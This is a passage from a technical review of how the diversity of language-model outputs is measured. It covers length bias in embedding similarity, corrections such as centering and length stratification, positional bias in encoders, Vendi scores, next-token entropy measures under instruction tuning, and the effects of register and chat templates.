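If a shared component inflates the score, an obvious remedy is centering, which subtracts the collection's average embedding from each vector. Researchers then usually rescale each result to length 1 (renormalize) and recompute the cosines.

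Centering did not remove the effect of length on Reddit comments. The DeBERTa score afterwards was 0.337 for comments cut to ten words, 0.026 at forty words and 0.321 at 150. The embeddings of very short and very long comments lie in separate regions away from the average, so those within each group still share a direction.

Centering also reversed the result of a well-known 2024 study by Doshi and Hauser, in which people wrote short stories, some of them after seeing ideas from a language model. The AI-assisted stories were more similar to one another than the unassisted ones were. Liu and Shu embedded the 293 stories again and found the same effect with all three encoders. After centering and renormalization, the AI-assisted stories appeared less similar to one another than the unassisted ones, by 0.23 to 0.39 standard deviations.

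An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a collection contains two AI-assisted stories for every unassisted one.

| | AI-assisted | Unassisted |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise cosine at first | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Average squared length after centering | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| Part of it that the group has in common | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Mean pairwise cosine after renormalization | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Most of the stories are AI-assisted, so the collection's average embedding is close to theirs, and subtracting it removes nearly everything they share. Each AI-assisted story is left with a short, mostly random vector. Renormalization scales these vectors to unit length, and their cosines with each other are near 0 because their directions are mostly random. The unassisted stories lie farther from the average, on one side of it, so they still share a direction after the subtraction. In the real data,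 too, the AI-assisted stories were closer to the overall average, and two thirds of that average came from them.

The error comes from the rescaling. Liu and Shu also measured the squared distance from each story to the average of the other stories in its group. Centering moves all the stories by the same amount, so it cannot change these distances. On this measure, the AI-assisted stories were again more alike, by 0.29 to 0.52 standard deviations. They were also 10% to 17% longer, and controlling for length reduced the DeBERTa effect to 0.21 standard deviations (*p* = 0.06), so length may account for some of it.

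Studies of mode collapse could easily make the same mistake. If a researcher pools outputs from one base model and four post-trained versions that resemble one another, the average embedding will lie near the post-trained outputs. Subtracting this average and renormalizing could then make the post-trained outputs look more varied than they are.

### Comparing texts of similar length

Liu and Shu's preferred correction compares comments of similar length, without changing the vectors. They divided the comments into five groups by length, with cuts at 15, 28, 47 and 86 words, computed *H* within each group, and averaged the five results with equal weight. Long comments still score higher than short ones, but having more long comments no longer raises a month's average.

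With DeBERTa, this stratification reduced the difference between conservatives and liberals from 3.96 standard deviations (*p* = 0.021) to 1.09 (*p* = 0.26). With mpnet on all 6.06 million comments, the difference was 0.00.

The stratified measure still detects other changes, so the correction does not simply remove every difference. Between 2019 and 2022, the squared distance between the average conservative and the average liberal comment in r/AskConservatives fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018, while a length placebo stayed below 0.001. A classifier also became worse at telling the two groups apart, but it used the same embeddings, so it is not independent confirmation. The two political camps seem to have converged before ChatGPT existed.

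Stratifying by length requires finer groups when lengths vary more. Liu and Shu's top group includes every comment above 86 words, and a similar group for language models could contain both a 100-word answer and a 10,000-word story. Stratification also requires the models' output lengths to overlap. Regression can control for length instead, but without overlap it has to extrapolate.

### Shared topic and shared voice

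Texts of equal length can still score as similar because they share a topic. Liu and Shu call a shared topic an agenda and distinguish it from a shared voice, which means discussing the topic in similar ways. For each week, they found the direction in which comments varied most and used its strength to measure the agenda. This measure explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity between threads in r/AskALiberal and 44% in r/AskConservatives.

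Liu and Shu then examined 30 political events chosen in advance. In the week of an event and the week after, similarity between threads rose by 1.3 to 2.1 times each series' usual variation. The increase was gone by the sixth week. When they removed the agenda direction, similarity did not rise. News therefore made people write about the same subjects without making them write more alike. A single direction is a crude representation of a topic, and Liu and Shu offer this only as a demonstration of the problem.

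In studies of mode collapse, the prompt sets the topic. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers to different prompts had almost the same average similarity whether they came from the same model (0.111) or from different ones (0.109). A model's style has little effect on the score when topics differ, although it might when they match. They also found that the cosine similarity of two answers to the same prompt only modestly predicts whether they express the same idea. Comparing answers to a single prompt keeps the topic constant, but in their measurements, answers expressing different ideas still had a baseline similarity of about 0.7.

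### Which studies are at risk

Liu and Shu reviewed 31 studies that use embeddings to measure homogenization or diversity, and judged whether length could have distorted each result.

| Encoder | Comparisons at one time: at risk | Comparisons over time: at risk |
|---|---|---|
| General language model | 3 of 4 | 1 of 1 |
| Commercial embedding service | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 |
| Trained for sentence similarity | 0 of 9 | 3 of 5 |
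| Other or unclear | 1 of 1 | 0 of 2 |

These ratings are their own judgements of how exposed ten studies are to the problem, and do not show that any of the studies is wrong. None of the comparisons over time that they could check adjusted similarity scores for length.

Sentence encoders have shown no problems in comparisons made at a single point in time, but this is less reassuring for research on language models. Doshi and Hauser's story conditions differed in length by less than a fifth, whereas a post-trained model's answers may be several times as long as its base model's. The change in BGE's scores when texts are truncated shows that such a difference in length can affect a sentence encoder's similarity scores.

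For future studies, Liu and Shu propose a protocol:

- Report the cosine of random pairs and how much of the score the leading directions account for.
- Use encoders trained for sentence similarity.
- Handle length explicitly, and investigate if centered and uncentered scores disagree.
- Publish the length-only placebo next to the main result.
- Separate shared topic from shared voice.
- Repeat the analysis with several encoders and baseline periods.
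- Run it on simulated data with no real effect, to see how often it finds one anyway.

The last check showed that their own time-series test was unreliable. With no change in length or content, it still found a significant break in 10% to 15% of runs, instead of the expected 5%.

The placebo takes little compute because it reuses embeddings the researcher already has. In a comparison of models, it would replace each answer with another answer of similar length to the same prompt, drawn from all the models together. This works only if the models' answer lengths overlap. If one model always writes 200 words and the other always writes 2,000, every replacement comes from the model that wrote the original, and the placebo reproduces the whole difference between the models, whatever its cause. The fixed-content simulation avoids this problem because it cuts a single pool of long answers to both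 models' lengths.

### Length, or changes of topic?

Researchers disagree about why long texts get similar embeddings. *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of the effect with a small encoder. The questions "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" had a cosine similarity of 0.06, which rose to 0.42 when each question was repeated 100 times, although repetition adds no meaning.

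One encoder, trained on pairs of questions that averaged about 14 tokens, spread out texts of around that length but let longer ones bunch together. Before this training, the same network bunched short texts together and spread out longer ones. An encoder's response to length therefore depends on the lengths in its training data, which helps explain the differences that Liu and Shu found.

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that length matters less than changes of topic within a text. Encoders pool, or average, many vectors into one, and pooling does little harm if the vectors already point the same way. Suppose a text has *k* sentences whose vectors have an average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) of *C* from one another. Gao and colleagues prove that the average distance from the pooled vector to the sentences is

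1 − √(1 − *C*(*k* − 1)/*k*).

For ten sentences, this is 0.05 if *C* is 0.1 and 0.26 if *C* is 0.5. The more varied a text is, the less its embedding resembles any of its sentences.

A second proof shows that pooling randomly chosen vectors brings the resulting texts closer together. But for inner products, this effect is divided by the number of texts, so it almost vanishes in a large collection. Most of the increase in cosine must then come from the same source as in the toy model, where pooling shortens the vectors and the common part makes up more of what is left.

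Gao and colleagues also lengthened sentences from scientific abstracts by repeating each one up to ten times, joining it to the sentences that followed, or joining it to random sentences from the collection. Repetition reduced the average distance between texts slowly, adding the following sentences reduced it faster, and adding random sentences reduced it about three times as much as repetition did. Length thus had some effect of its own, but mixing topics had a larger one.

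In the toy model, the cosine of two unrelated texts still rises with length if part of each text's specific content is a topic that runs through all its segments. If the topic accounts for 1 of that content's 4 units of variance, the cosine for texts of *k* segments is 1/(2 + 3/*k*). This is 0.36 for four segments and 0.46 for sixteen, compared with 0.5 and 0.8 without such a topic.

Embedding similarity can make higher diversity within outputs look like mode collapse across them. Suppose one model's long stories each cover a flood, a rail strike and a court case, while another model's stories each cover a single event. Even if no two stories share an event, the first model's stories may have more similar embeddings because each embedding averages over more subjects.

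Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, reports some evidence against a direct effect of length. Foland used MiniLM, a small sentence encoder, to embed paraphrases of 490 paragraphs, most of them 40 to 100 words long, and found no single embedding dimension that correlated strongly with length. Similarity between a paragraph and its paraphrase fell when their lengths differed greatly, but such paraphrases probably also differ more in meaning. The result is consistent with mpnet's stability on short comments but does not show how either encoder behaves on a long story.

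### Why the opening counts most

An embedding also does not represent all parts of a long text equally. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, inserted irrelevant placeholder text into documents and compared the embeddings before and after. Inserting text at the beginning lowered the cosine similarity by up to 12.3% more than inserting it at the end.

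Writers often put important information first, so Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences and repeated their analysis. The first sentence still had the most influence. They suspect this bias comes from training, because developers usually cut off the ends of long training texts, so encoders are trained more on openings. The size of the bias varied with how an encoder represents word order. With one common method, inserting text a fifth as long as the original reduced the cosine similarity to 0.819 when the insertion was at the beginning and 0.968 when it was at the end. With another method, the figures were 0.981 and 0.999.

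Schuhmacher, Michail and colleagues (2026), in *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings*, tested much longer texts by joining three to six Wikipedia articles into documents of up to 8,192 tokens. They rearranged the articles so that each one appeared in every position. Whichever article came first was best represented in the document's embedding. The bias was smaller in English and Chinese than in German, Italian, Korean or Hindi.

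In one of Schuhmacher and colleagues' two encoders, the internal step that gathers information from the text gave the most weight to its beginning. They spread this weight evenly over the text, which improved how well the later articles were represented without retraining. *PosIR* (2026) finds a bias toward the beginning in Qwen3-Embedding-8B but toward the end in NV-Embed-v2.

An encoder that favours openings would overstate the similarity of ten stories that all begin with a dog waiting at a door but then follow different plots. It would do the same for chat replies that begin with a stock phrase. A researcher could check for this by removing the first paragraph of each text and scoring the rest. The same encoder would understate the similarity of ten stories with different openings and the same ending.

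### Does the Vendi score escape?

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, propose a different way to summarize the similarities. Put the similarities between all *n* outputs in a table, with 1 on the diagonal, and divide every entry by *n*. The eigenvalues λᵢ of this matrix add up to 1 and measure how strongly the outputs spread in each independent direction. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

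*VS* = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ).

The score equals 1 if all *n* outputs are identical and *n* if they have nothing in common. A score of 5 means the set is as diverse as five completely different outputs.

The Vendi score is easier to interpret than average dissimilarity. If a model spreads its outputs evenly over two, four or eight completely different ideas, the average dissimilarity is about 0.5, 0.75 or 0.875, so it rises less with each doubling. The Vendi score is 2, 4 or 8, the same as the number of ideas.

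But the Vendi score depends entirely on the similarities used to compute it, so if these are embedding cosines, it has the same problem with length. For 50 unrelated texts in the first toy model, the score is 35.6 when each text has one segment, 13.5 with four segments and 3.5 with sixteen. A researcher might conclude that the model had gone from about 36 ideas to fewer than four, although the texts were unrelated at every length.

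In Liu and Shu's tests, the Vendi score behaved like the centered cosine, so it did not solve the length problem. Karouzos and colleagues note that the Vendi score and the average embedding distance do not independently confirm each other if they use the same similarities. This also applies to embedding distances between mathematical solutions.

Matching length helps more than changing the formula. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let three copies of a model converse for 1,000 rounds and compared Vendi scores for early and late text with the same number of tokens. The score, divided by the number of texts, fell by 0.020 from early to late text (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). Human discussions on Reddit, matched for topic and total tokens, scored 0.313 higher than the models' conversations. Individual comments may still have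 differed in length, so shorter human comments could explain some of this gap.

Kong and colleagues also compute a score by embedding ten rounds of conversation as one text. The cosine distance between the first ten rounds and the late conversation was only 0.192, which they interpret as a failure to explore. But pooling so many messages would reduce the distance in almost any conversation. Their comparison with people is stronger evidence, since human discussions with the same token budget moved 0.140 farther.

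### From 100 words to thousands

Liu and Shu used comments and answers averaging around 100 words, and their DeBERTa encoder read at most 256 tokens of each. Gao and colleagues joined at most ten sentences. Schuhmacher and colleagues used longer documents, but they measured how well an embedding represents each part of a document, not how similar unrelated documents are. None of these studies shows how mean pairwise cosine changes between 1,000 and 20,000 words.

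The toy model suggests that the effect of length levels off. For unrelated texts without a continuous topic, the cosine rises from 0.2 at one segment to 0.8 at 16, but only to 0.98 at 160. A difference in length would therefore change the scores of long texts less, but those scores would also have less room to reflect differences in content. The levelling-off assumes that an encoder averages a long text as it does a short one. Xiao and colleagues' results make that doubtful for texts much longer than those in the encoder's training data, so mpnet may not be stable at 5,000 words even though it is stable up to 150.

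Many encoders also cannot process a long output in full. MiniLM accepts up to 512 tokens, or about 400 words, which is 2% of a 20,000-word story. Even a limit of 8,192 tokens covers less than a third of it. If researchers cut off the rest, as Lee and colleagues did with overlong texts, length stops affecting the score once every output exceeds the limit. The score would then miss any collapse in the later chapters, even though it might appear to have the stability that researchers want.

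Researchers can test their encoder by cutting the same set of long outputs to 100, 500, 2,000 and 5,000 words and computing *H* at each length. If *H* changes with length by as much as it differs between the models, the comparison needs a correction. They can also embed passages of equal size, such as 200 words, and compare passages from different outputs. Each passage then fits within the encoder's input limit, and the encoder pools about the same amount of text each time. But two stories may reach the same event thousands of words apart, so researchers still have to decide which passages to compare.

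## Do token probabilities give a length-free measure?

The scores described so far use only finished texts. A language model also assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it could write next, and some researchers measure diversity from these probabilities. These measures don't need word counts or encoders, but they still depend on length, because total uncertainty grows as an output gets longer and the average per token usually falls. Neither measure separates variation in ideas from variation in wording.

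### Three summaries of next-token entropy

If the possible next tokens have probabilities *p*, the entropy of that step is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

The exponential of the entropy is the effective number of choices. Two equally likely tokens give 2 and a hundred give 100, but two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give only 1.4. At every step, one option is a marker that ends the output, so the entropy includes uncertainty about when to stop.

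Cheng and colleagues picture all the outputs a model could write as a tree that branches at every token. Let *S* be the sum of the step entropies along one output and *N* its length in tokens. They compare three summaries:

- Canopy entropy is the average of *S* over many outputs.
- Generation perplexity is exp(average *S* / average *N*), so every token counts equally.
- The branching factor divides each output's entropy by its own length, averages the results, and takes the exponential, so every output counts equally, however short. It leaves out uncertainty about length.

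Canopy entropy equals the joint entropy of an output's length and content. This follows from the chain rule, under which a sequence's total uncertainty is the sum of the uncertainties at each step, given the earlier steps. The exponential of canopy entropy is the effective number of different outputs.

The three summaries can disagree about which model is more diverse. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, half of model A's outputs have two words, each chosen from 100 equally likely words, and half have ten words, each chosen from two. We can compare it with model B, which always writes ten words and chooses each from four.

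| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Branching factor | 14.1 | 4.0 |
| Generation perplexity | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| Canopy entropy | 8.8 | 13.9 |
| Effective number of outputs | 6,400 | 1,048,576 |

Model A's short outputs have an entropy of 2 log 100, or 9.2, and its long ones have an entropy of 10 log 2, or 6.9. The average is 8.1, and the choice between short and long adds log 2, or 0.7, for a total of 8.8. Model A has the higher branching factor because of its two-word outputs, but model B has over 160 times as many effective outputs. A rate such as the branching factor can therefore be high even when a model writes very little, while total entropy can be high because a model rambles.

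### Why dividing by length is not enough

The probability of a sequence shrinks roughly exponentially with its length, so the negative logarithm of that probability grows roughly in proportion to length. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) therefore interprets dividing this logarithm by length as assuming that an output's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. This assumption is only sometimes approximately true.

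Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, sampled 50 outputs per prompt from Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and computed the branching factor for every five tokens. It usually fell as the output went on, in both base and tuned models, and even when the prompt was a string of random characters. A 1,000-token answer will therefore tend to have a lower branching factor than its first 100 tokens, much as it has a lower type-token ratio.

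To find the cause, Yang and colleagues replaced the first 30 or 60 tokens of an output with random ones and let the model continue. The branching factor jumped, then generally fell again. They conclude that a model's text becomes more predictable as the model conditions on its own earlier text, and that tuning affects how low the branching factor is and how steeply it falls at first.

A fair comparison therefore has to use the same positions. Yang and colleagues did this for multiple-choice questions and found that models trained to reason at length had a lower branching factor than ordinary tuned models at every cut-off, including the earliest, so their longer outputs could not explain the whole difference.

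*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem in translation, summarisation and mathematics. Total uncertainty rose with output length, while perplexity and average token entropy fell, even though both already divide by length. The paper's correction fits a straight line that predicts the score from length, then subtracts the predicted score from the actual one. If the line predicts 0.6 for a 200-token output that scores 0.5, the corrected score is −0.1. In summarisation and mathematics, where quality also varies with length, the method adds the trend in quality back.

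Vashurin and colleagues designed this method to predict the quality of single outputs, and using it to compare models would take more care. Residuals from a fitted line average zero, so fitting a separate line to each model would erase any overall difference between the models. Fitting one line to all the models avoids this, but if one model writes all the long outputs, the fit cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of the model.

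### What instruction tuning does to entropy and length

Cheng and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B on mathematics, coding, sentence completion and stories. For each task they used 100 prompts with 100 rollouts each, capped at 4,000 tokens. Both per-token measures fell after tuning in all twelve comparisons, often by 60% to 80%, but by only about 5% for Qwen on mathematics.

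Yang and colleagues likewise found that base models had branching factors two to five times as high as tuned ones. At the start of an output, the gap could be tenfold, from 12 to 1.2. They also used story writing to measure which stage of training was responsible. In one public training pipeline, supervised tuning on example answers lowered the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35. Further training on preferences lowered it only to 2.17, whether by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, or by reinforcement learning. In Olmo 2, supervised tuning also caused the larger drop in the 7-billion-parameter version (42.3%, against 20.5% for DPO), but DPO caused the larger drop in the 13-billion version (25.6%, against 14.9% for supervised tuning).

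Total entropy fell in mathematics, coding and sentence completion, but not always in stories. The average lengths below are calculated from the paper's perplexities and totals, since the paper does not report them.

| Stories, base → tuned | Branching factor | Generation perplexity | Canopy entropy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 4.03 → 2.11 | 3.57 → 2.28 | 445 → 454 | 350 → 550 |
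| Llama | 8.24 → 3.07 | 7.40 → 2.93 | 1,320 → 471 | 660 → 440 |
| Gemma | 8.68 → 2.16 | 7.98 → 2.22 | 692 → 892 | 330 → 1,120 |

Gemma's total entropy rose by 29% because its stories became more than three times as long, which outweighed a 62% drop in entropy per token. Llama's stories became shorter, and its total fell by 64%. Qwen's total rose by 2%, which is less than its standard error of 3.5%.

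Two of Cheng and colleagues' checks weaken the evidence that totals rise. Their main analysis counted only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, which misses more of base models' entropy because these models spread probability over more tokens. They also tested prompts that each contained five worked examples.

| Change in canopy entropy for stories | Top 100 tokens | Top 5,000 tokens | Five examples in the prompt |
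|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | +2% | −25% | −80% |
| Llama | −64% | −51% | −88% |
| Gemma | +29% | +4% (± 7%) | −46% |

The examples changed the result because they changed when models stopped. Without them, base models often treated a prompt as unfinished text, added a sentence and stopped. When a prompt described a student struggling to combine a job with her courses, base Llama only added a question about how she could decide what to do. With five examples, base models often answered the prompt and then invented more questions and answers. On mathematics, base Gemma's total rose from 487 to 2,560 although its branching factor fell from 4.98 to 3.53. Much of that total probably comes from the extra questions. The short answers to the example story prompts also made the tuned models write less.

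### Do longer outputs have more entropy per token?

Cheng and colleagues also argue that tuning changes how entropy per token varies with output length. For each prompt, they correlated the lengths of the 100 outputs with their entropy per token, then averaged the correlations over prompts. A negative value means a model's longer outputs tend to be more predictable per token than its shorter ones.

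The correlation increased after tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons. For Qwen on coding, it went from −0.41 to 0.61, and for Gemma on stories, from −0.17 to −0.02. With five examples in the prompt, it increased in 9 of 12. Cheng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that longer outputs stay informative instead of becoming redundant.

The shift is fairly robust, but this interpretation is less secure. In base Llama's stories, the correlation was −0.24 with the top 100 tokens and 0.20 with the top 5,000, so its sign depended on how much of the distribution was included. Gemma's increase on stories also shrank to 0.01 (standard error 0.03) with 5,000 tokens.

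High entropy also means only that the next token is hard to predict, which can happen in a plot with many possible turns or in text that has stopped making sense. With 5,000 tokens counted, tuned Llama had a branching factor of 1.63 on mathematics but a generation perplexity of 4.95. Such a gap arises when a few very long outputs have much higher entropy than the rest. The correlation there was 0.69, the highest for any tuned model. A few solutions that degenerated into nonsense could produce these numbers.

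The correlation is also compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that outputs become more predictable as they continue. The correlation compares whole outputs, whereas Yang and colleagues tracked changes within outputs. Long outputs could be less predictable on average even if every output became more predictable toward its end.

### Wordings are not ideas

All of these measures count two phrasings of the same idea as different. Suppose one model has memorised ten lost-dog stories of 1,000 tokens, each with its own plot, and outputs one at random. Its total entropy is log 10, or 2.3. Another model always writes the same 1,000-token story, except that at 100 points it chooses between two equally likely synonyms. Its total entropy is 100 log 2, or 69, which is 30 times as high, and its branching factor is also higher (1.07 against 1.002). The model that has collapsed onto one plot therefore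 looks more diverse by both measures.

The published totals suggest that most of the entropy in real stories comes from variation in wording. Base Gemma's total of 692 nats corresponds to about 10³⁰⁰ effective outputs, and tuned Gemma's 892 nats to about 10³⁸⁷. These cannot all be different plots, so nearly all of the increase from base to tuned could come from having more places to vary the wording.

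Yang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and regard the branching factor as a complement to measures of meaning. They also found that the correlation between the branching factor and distinct-*n* was strongly positive, strongly negative or absent, depending on the model and task.

### Does tuning turn entropy into semantic diversity?

Cheng and colleagues used a regression to try to connect token entropy to meaning. For every prompt and model, they embedded the 100 outputs and computed the average cosine distance *D* between pairs. They predicted *D* from entropy per token, controlling for task, prompt, model family and average length. The control for length was a flexible curve that could differ between base and tuned models.

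The regression predicts log(*D*/(1 − *D*)), which keeps *D* between 0 and 1. A one-standard-deviation increase in entropy per token raised this quantity by 0.69 in base models and 2.01 in tuned ones. If *D* started at 0.20, it would rise to 0.33 in a base model and 0.65 in a tuned one. Cheng and colleagues conclude that tuned models convert token uncertainty into semantic diversity more efficiently, and that tuning reorganises uncertainty rather than simply removing it.

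A steeper slope means diversity falls faster as entropy falls, and tuning lowered entropy per token in every comparison. In the regression, tuned models also had lower baseline diversity at the same entropy and length.

The slope may be steeper among tuned models only because they have fewer choices, rather than because of efficiency. The tuned models' average branching factors ranged from 1.04 to 3.07, and the base models' from 1.23 to 9.49. If extra entropy matters much more when a model has few choices than when it has many, this difference alone would make the slope steeper. The regression cannot rule this out because it fits a straight line in entropy to each group.

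The outcome is also an embedding distance, which can depend on length. Controlling for average length helps, but a model whose outputs vary widely in length may still get larger distances. The main regression has no term for the spread of lengths. Cheng and colleagues added one in the analysis with five examples per prompt, and a wider spread predicted higher diversity.

The most useful check compares outputs with a language model instead of embeddings. Cheng and colleagues took 24 outputs per prompt and model and had a language model judge whether each pair was similar in meaning. They grouped outputs connected by a chain of similar pairs and computed the entropy of the group sizes, a variant of the semantic entropy that *Semantic Uncertainty* introduced. The score is 0 if all 24 outputs fall into one group and log 2 if they form two equal groups.

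| Measure of semantic diversity | Slope in tuned models ÷ slope in base models |
|---|---|
| Cosine distance, main encoder | 2.9 |
| Cosine distance, E5-Mistral encoder | 4.6 |
| Vendi score, main encoder | 2.8 |
| Groups judged by a language model | 1.7 |

The slope was still steeper after tuning, but the increase was much smaller than with any of the embedding measures. This regression also handled prompts and length differently, which may partly explain why the increase was smaller.

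Springer and colleagues measure content more directly, using entropy over labels such as a story's location and genre. They started every base model's story with "Once upon a time", which should have made base models less likely to stop after a fragment. Tuned Qwen and Llama models still had lower label entropy than their base versions. Asking a tuned model to brainstorm first, or to write several different stories in one context, did not close the gap. In their own training runs, more instruction data reduced diversity further.

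These results are stronger evidence that tuning reduces diversity than that it reorganises it. Entropy per token fell in every comparison, label entropy also fell, and the increases in total entropy did not hold when the analysis changed. Tuning seems to change how entropy relates to length and meaning, but this does not show that it preserves the range of ideas.

### What the method requires

These measures need the model's probabilities as well as its text. For long outputs, Yang and colleagues use a shortcut that needs only the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. The average of −log *p* over these tokens converges to the average step entropy as the output gets longer, and they consider the shortcut safe beyond about 20 to 50 tokens. But a researcher who has only transcripts from a closed model cannot use even this shortcut. Human texts also come without these probabilities, so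 researchers cannot use the method to tell whether people would have written more varied answers.

The branching factor depends on how a model splits text into tokens, although *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a thesis with a chapter based on Yang and colleagues' work, calls it "token-invariant". Yang and colleagues advise against comparing raw values between model families and recommend the ratio of base to tuned values within each family. This ratio still depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a base model's outputs have a total entropy of 140 nats and a tuned model's 70. If both write 100 tokens, their branching factors are 4.06 and 2.01, a ratio of 2.0. If another tokenizer splits the same texts into 200 tokens, the ratio is 1.4. The ratio of the entropies is 2 in both cases, so it is the safer number to report.

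Part of the low entropy of tuned models may also come from their register. Yang and colleagues had base Llama-3-70B write answers, with a small tuned model supplying one word whenever the base model was unsure of the next token. Most of these words came early, and the base model's branching factor then dropped quickly. The researchers suggest that tuning steers a model toward stock phrases such as "Sure", after which even a base model's text is predictable. The inserted words could also have narrowed the content of the answers, and the experiment did not separate this effect from that of register.

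## How does register change a diversity score?

Registers differ in how much they repeat, so two texts of equal length can get different diversity scores even if neither comes from a collapsed model. A lease repeats "the Tenant" because a second name might suggest a second person, and a proof repeats its technical terms for a similar reason. News reports contain many names and places that occur only once or twice, which adds distinct words. Chat replies reuse headings, numbered lists and closing offers of help, so unrelated replies share word sequences.

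Repetition can also be good writing. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) points out that anaphora, in which successive sentences begin with the same words, can add rhetorical weight. For example, a eulogy might start five sentences with "She taught us" for emphasis, even though five different openings would make its wording more varied.

### Describing registers by their grammar

In 1988 Douglas Biber introduced a method that describes registers by grammar instead of subject matter. A program counts 67 features in each text, including past-tense verbs, pronouns and nominalisations, and a statistical analysis finds which features tend to occur together. These features occur together because they serve the same purpose. *Register Variation Remains Stable Across 60 Languages* (2022) explains that the past tense and third-person pronouns are both common in narration because a writer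 needs them to tell a story.

Biber found six such groups of features, which he called dimensions, in texts from 23 registers. One dimension runs from involved language, such as conversation, to informational prose, and another from narrative to non-narrative. A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts, so the method can place texts on scales without giving each a single label. Biber (2012) argued that the average patterns in a general collection of English do not accurately describe any register, because speech and academic writing differ so much. An average diversity score over chat, fiction and proofs has the same weakness.

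Nieth and colleagues measured the 67 features in texts from seven instruction-tuned models in five registers, with a separate prompt based on the circumstances of each human text. They measured how much a set of texts varied in style by adding up the variances of all the features. In academic writing, how-to articles, fiction and news, the models generally varied less than people, although two matched people in academic writing. In conversation, the models varied more than people. Their conversations were also especially unlike human ones, so the extra variation may come from failing to keep to the register. A researcher who tested only conversation could conclude that post-trained models have no problem with stylistic diversity.

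The ranking of models also changed with register. Qwen models came closest to human writing in conversation, fiction and news, while Apertus 70B came closest in academic writing and how-to articles.

Instruction-tuned models also seem to keep one style across registers. Reinhart and colleagues conclude that the models' text does not follow familiar genre conventions. According to the summary of their experiment in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), a classifier used 66 of Biber's features to identify which of seven sources, a person or one of six models, had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with about 14% for guessing if the sources were equally common. The differences from human writing persisted in larger models.

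Much of the evidence on vocabulary comes from a few registers. Of the 44 studies that Terčon and Dobrovoljc surveyed, 14 used scientific texts, 10 used news and 10 used essays. Their near-universal finding that AI text has less lexical diversity may not hold for fiction or chat. In *Human vs. LLM Creativity*, the difference in vocabulary diversity between models and people depended on the style of the text.

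### Several registers in one text

A label such as "story" or "news report" may not fit every part of a text. McCarthy (2010), in *GPAT*, cites an estimate from earlier work with colleagues that a text is only about 83% homogeneous in genre. In narratives, the other 17% mostly resembles history writing, and in history texts it mostly resembles narrative. In science texts, it is split equally between the two.

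The estimate comes from research in which readers judged whether single textbook sentences were narrative, history or science, so some apparent mixing may be misreading. All three expert readers took a sentence about the psychologist Watson for narrative, perhaps because the name made them think of Sherlock Holmes. But Gracheva (2023), who studied 112 speakers in seven registers, also notes that registers vary between texts and even within them. *Linguistic variation within registers* proposes that some of this variation depends on how researchers define a text. A chat reply with an explanation, a block of code and a list of warnings could count as one text or three.

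Mixing registers within a text is a problem for many length corrections, because they treat one part of the text as a fair sample of the rest. If a reply starts with a paragraph of prose and continues with a long table, its first 400 words are a poor sample of the whole.

Mixing registers affects local and global indices differently. MATTR, which averages the type-token ratio over short windows, gives a mixed reply roughly the average of its registers' scores, weighted by their share of the text. If prose scores 0.80 and lists score 0.50, a reply that is 5% lists scores about 0.79, and one that is 40% lists scores about 0.68. The second reply looks less varied even though its prose and its lists are each as varied as the first reply's.

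A text that mixes registers can score higher on a global diversity index than any of its parts, as can a text that changes subject halfway through. A model could therefore raise its score by adding a legal disclaimer to every story, even though this would make its stories more alike.

### What the chat format does to diversity

A prompt's format can determine the register of the answer. Instruction-tuned models usually receive requests inside a chat template, which marks the user's and assistant's turns. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five such models the same instructions with and without the template. Outputs were more diverse without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons across nine tasks. For Llama-3-8B on one set of short stories, removing the template doubled the average embedding distance between responses, from 0.19 to 0.38.

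They also asked for a random news item 1,024 times. The results were overwhelmingly about science with the template, but also covered sport, health and politics with the bare instruction. The template evidently affected content as well as style.

To find out which part of the template was responsible, Yun and colleagues replaced its special markers with meaningless ones, then tried plain-text labels for the user and the assistant. Both versions still produced less diverse outputs than the bare instruction. The models seem to react to dialogue layout in general, not only to the exact markers from their training.

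The embedding distances probably overstate the effect. Without the template, outputs also varied more in length and number of sentences, and the main comparison does not adjust for this. A tuned model may also fail to treat a bare instruction as a request, so some of the added variety may be poor answers. One model that Yun and colleagues trained solved 39% of a set of school mathematics problems with the template but 24% without it. The news topics are better evidence, because topic labels depend much less on length or phrasing.

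A further experiment removed the chat format from training as well. The resulting model solved 44% of the mathematics problems, so quality did not suffer. The average distance between its answers to factual questions was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the model that used the chat format in both training and testing. But the gain was small on two of the three story tasks (0.40 against 0.36, and 0.39 against 0.38). The chat format therefore explains some of the lost diversity, but perhaps not much of it in stories.

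### Grammar and vocabulary can disagree

Even within one register, a model can vary less than people at one level of language and more at another. In *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory*, Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) compared opening paragraphs from the *New York Times* with versions that six language models wrote from the headline and the first three words. All six models predate the first of the articles, which appeared in October 2023, so they could not have been trained on the originals.

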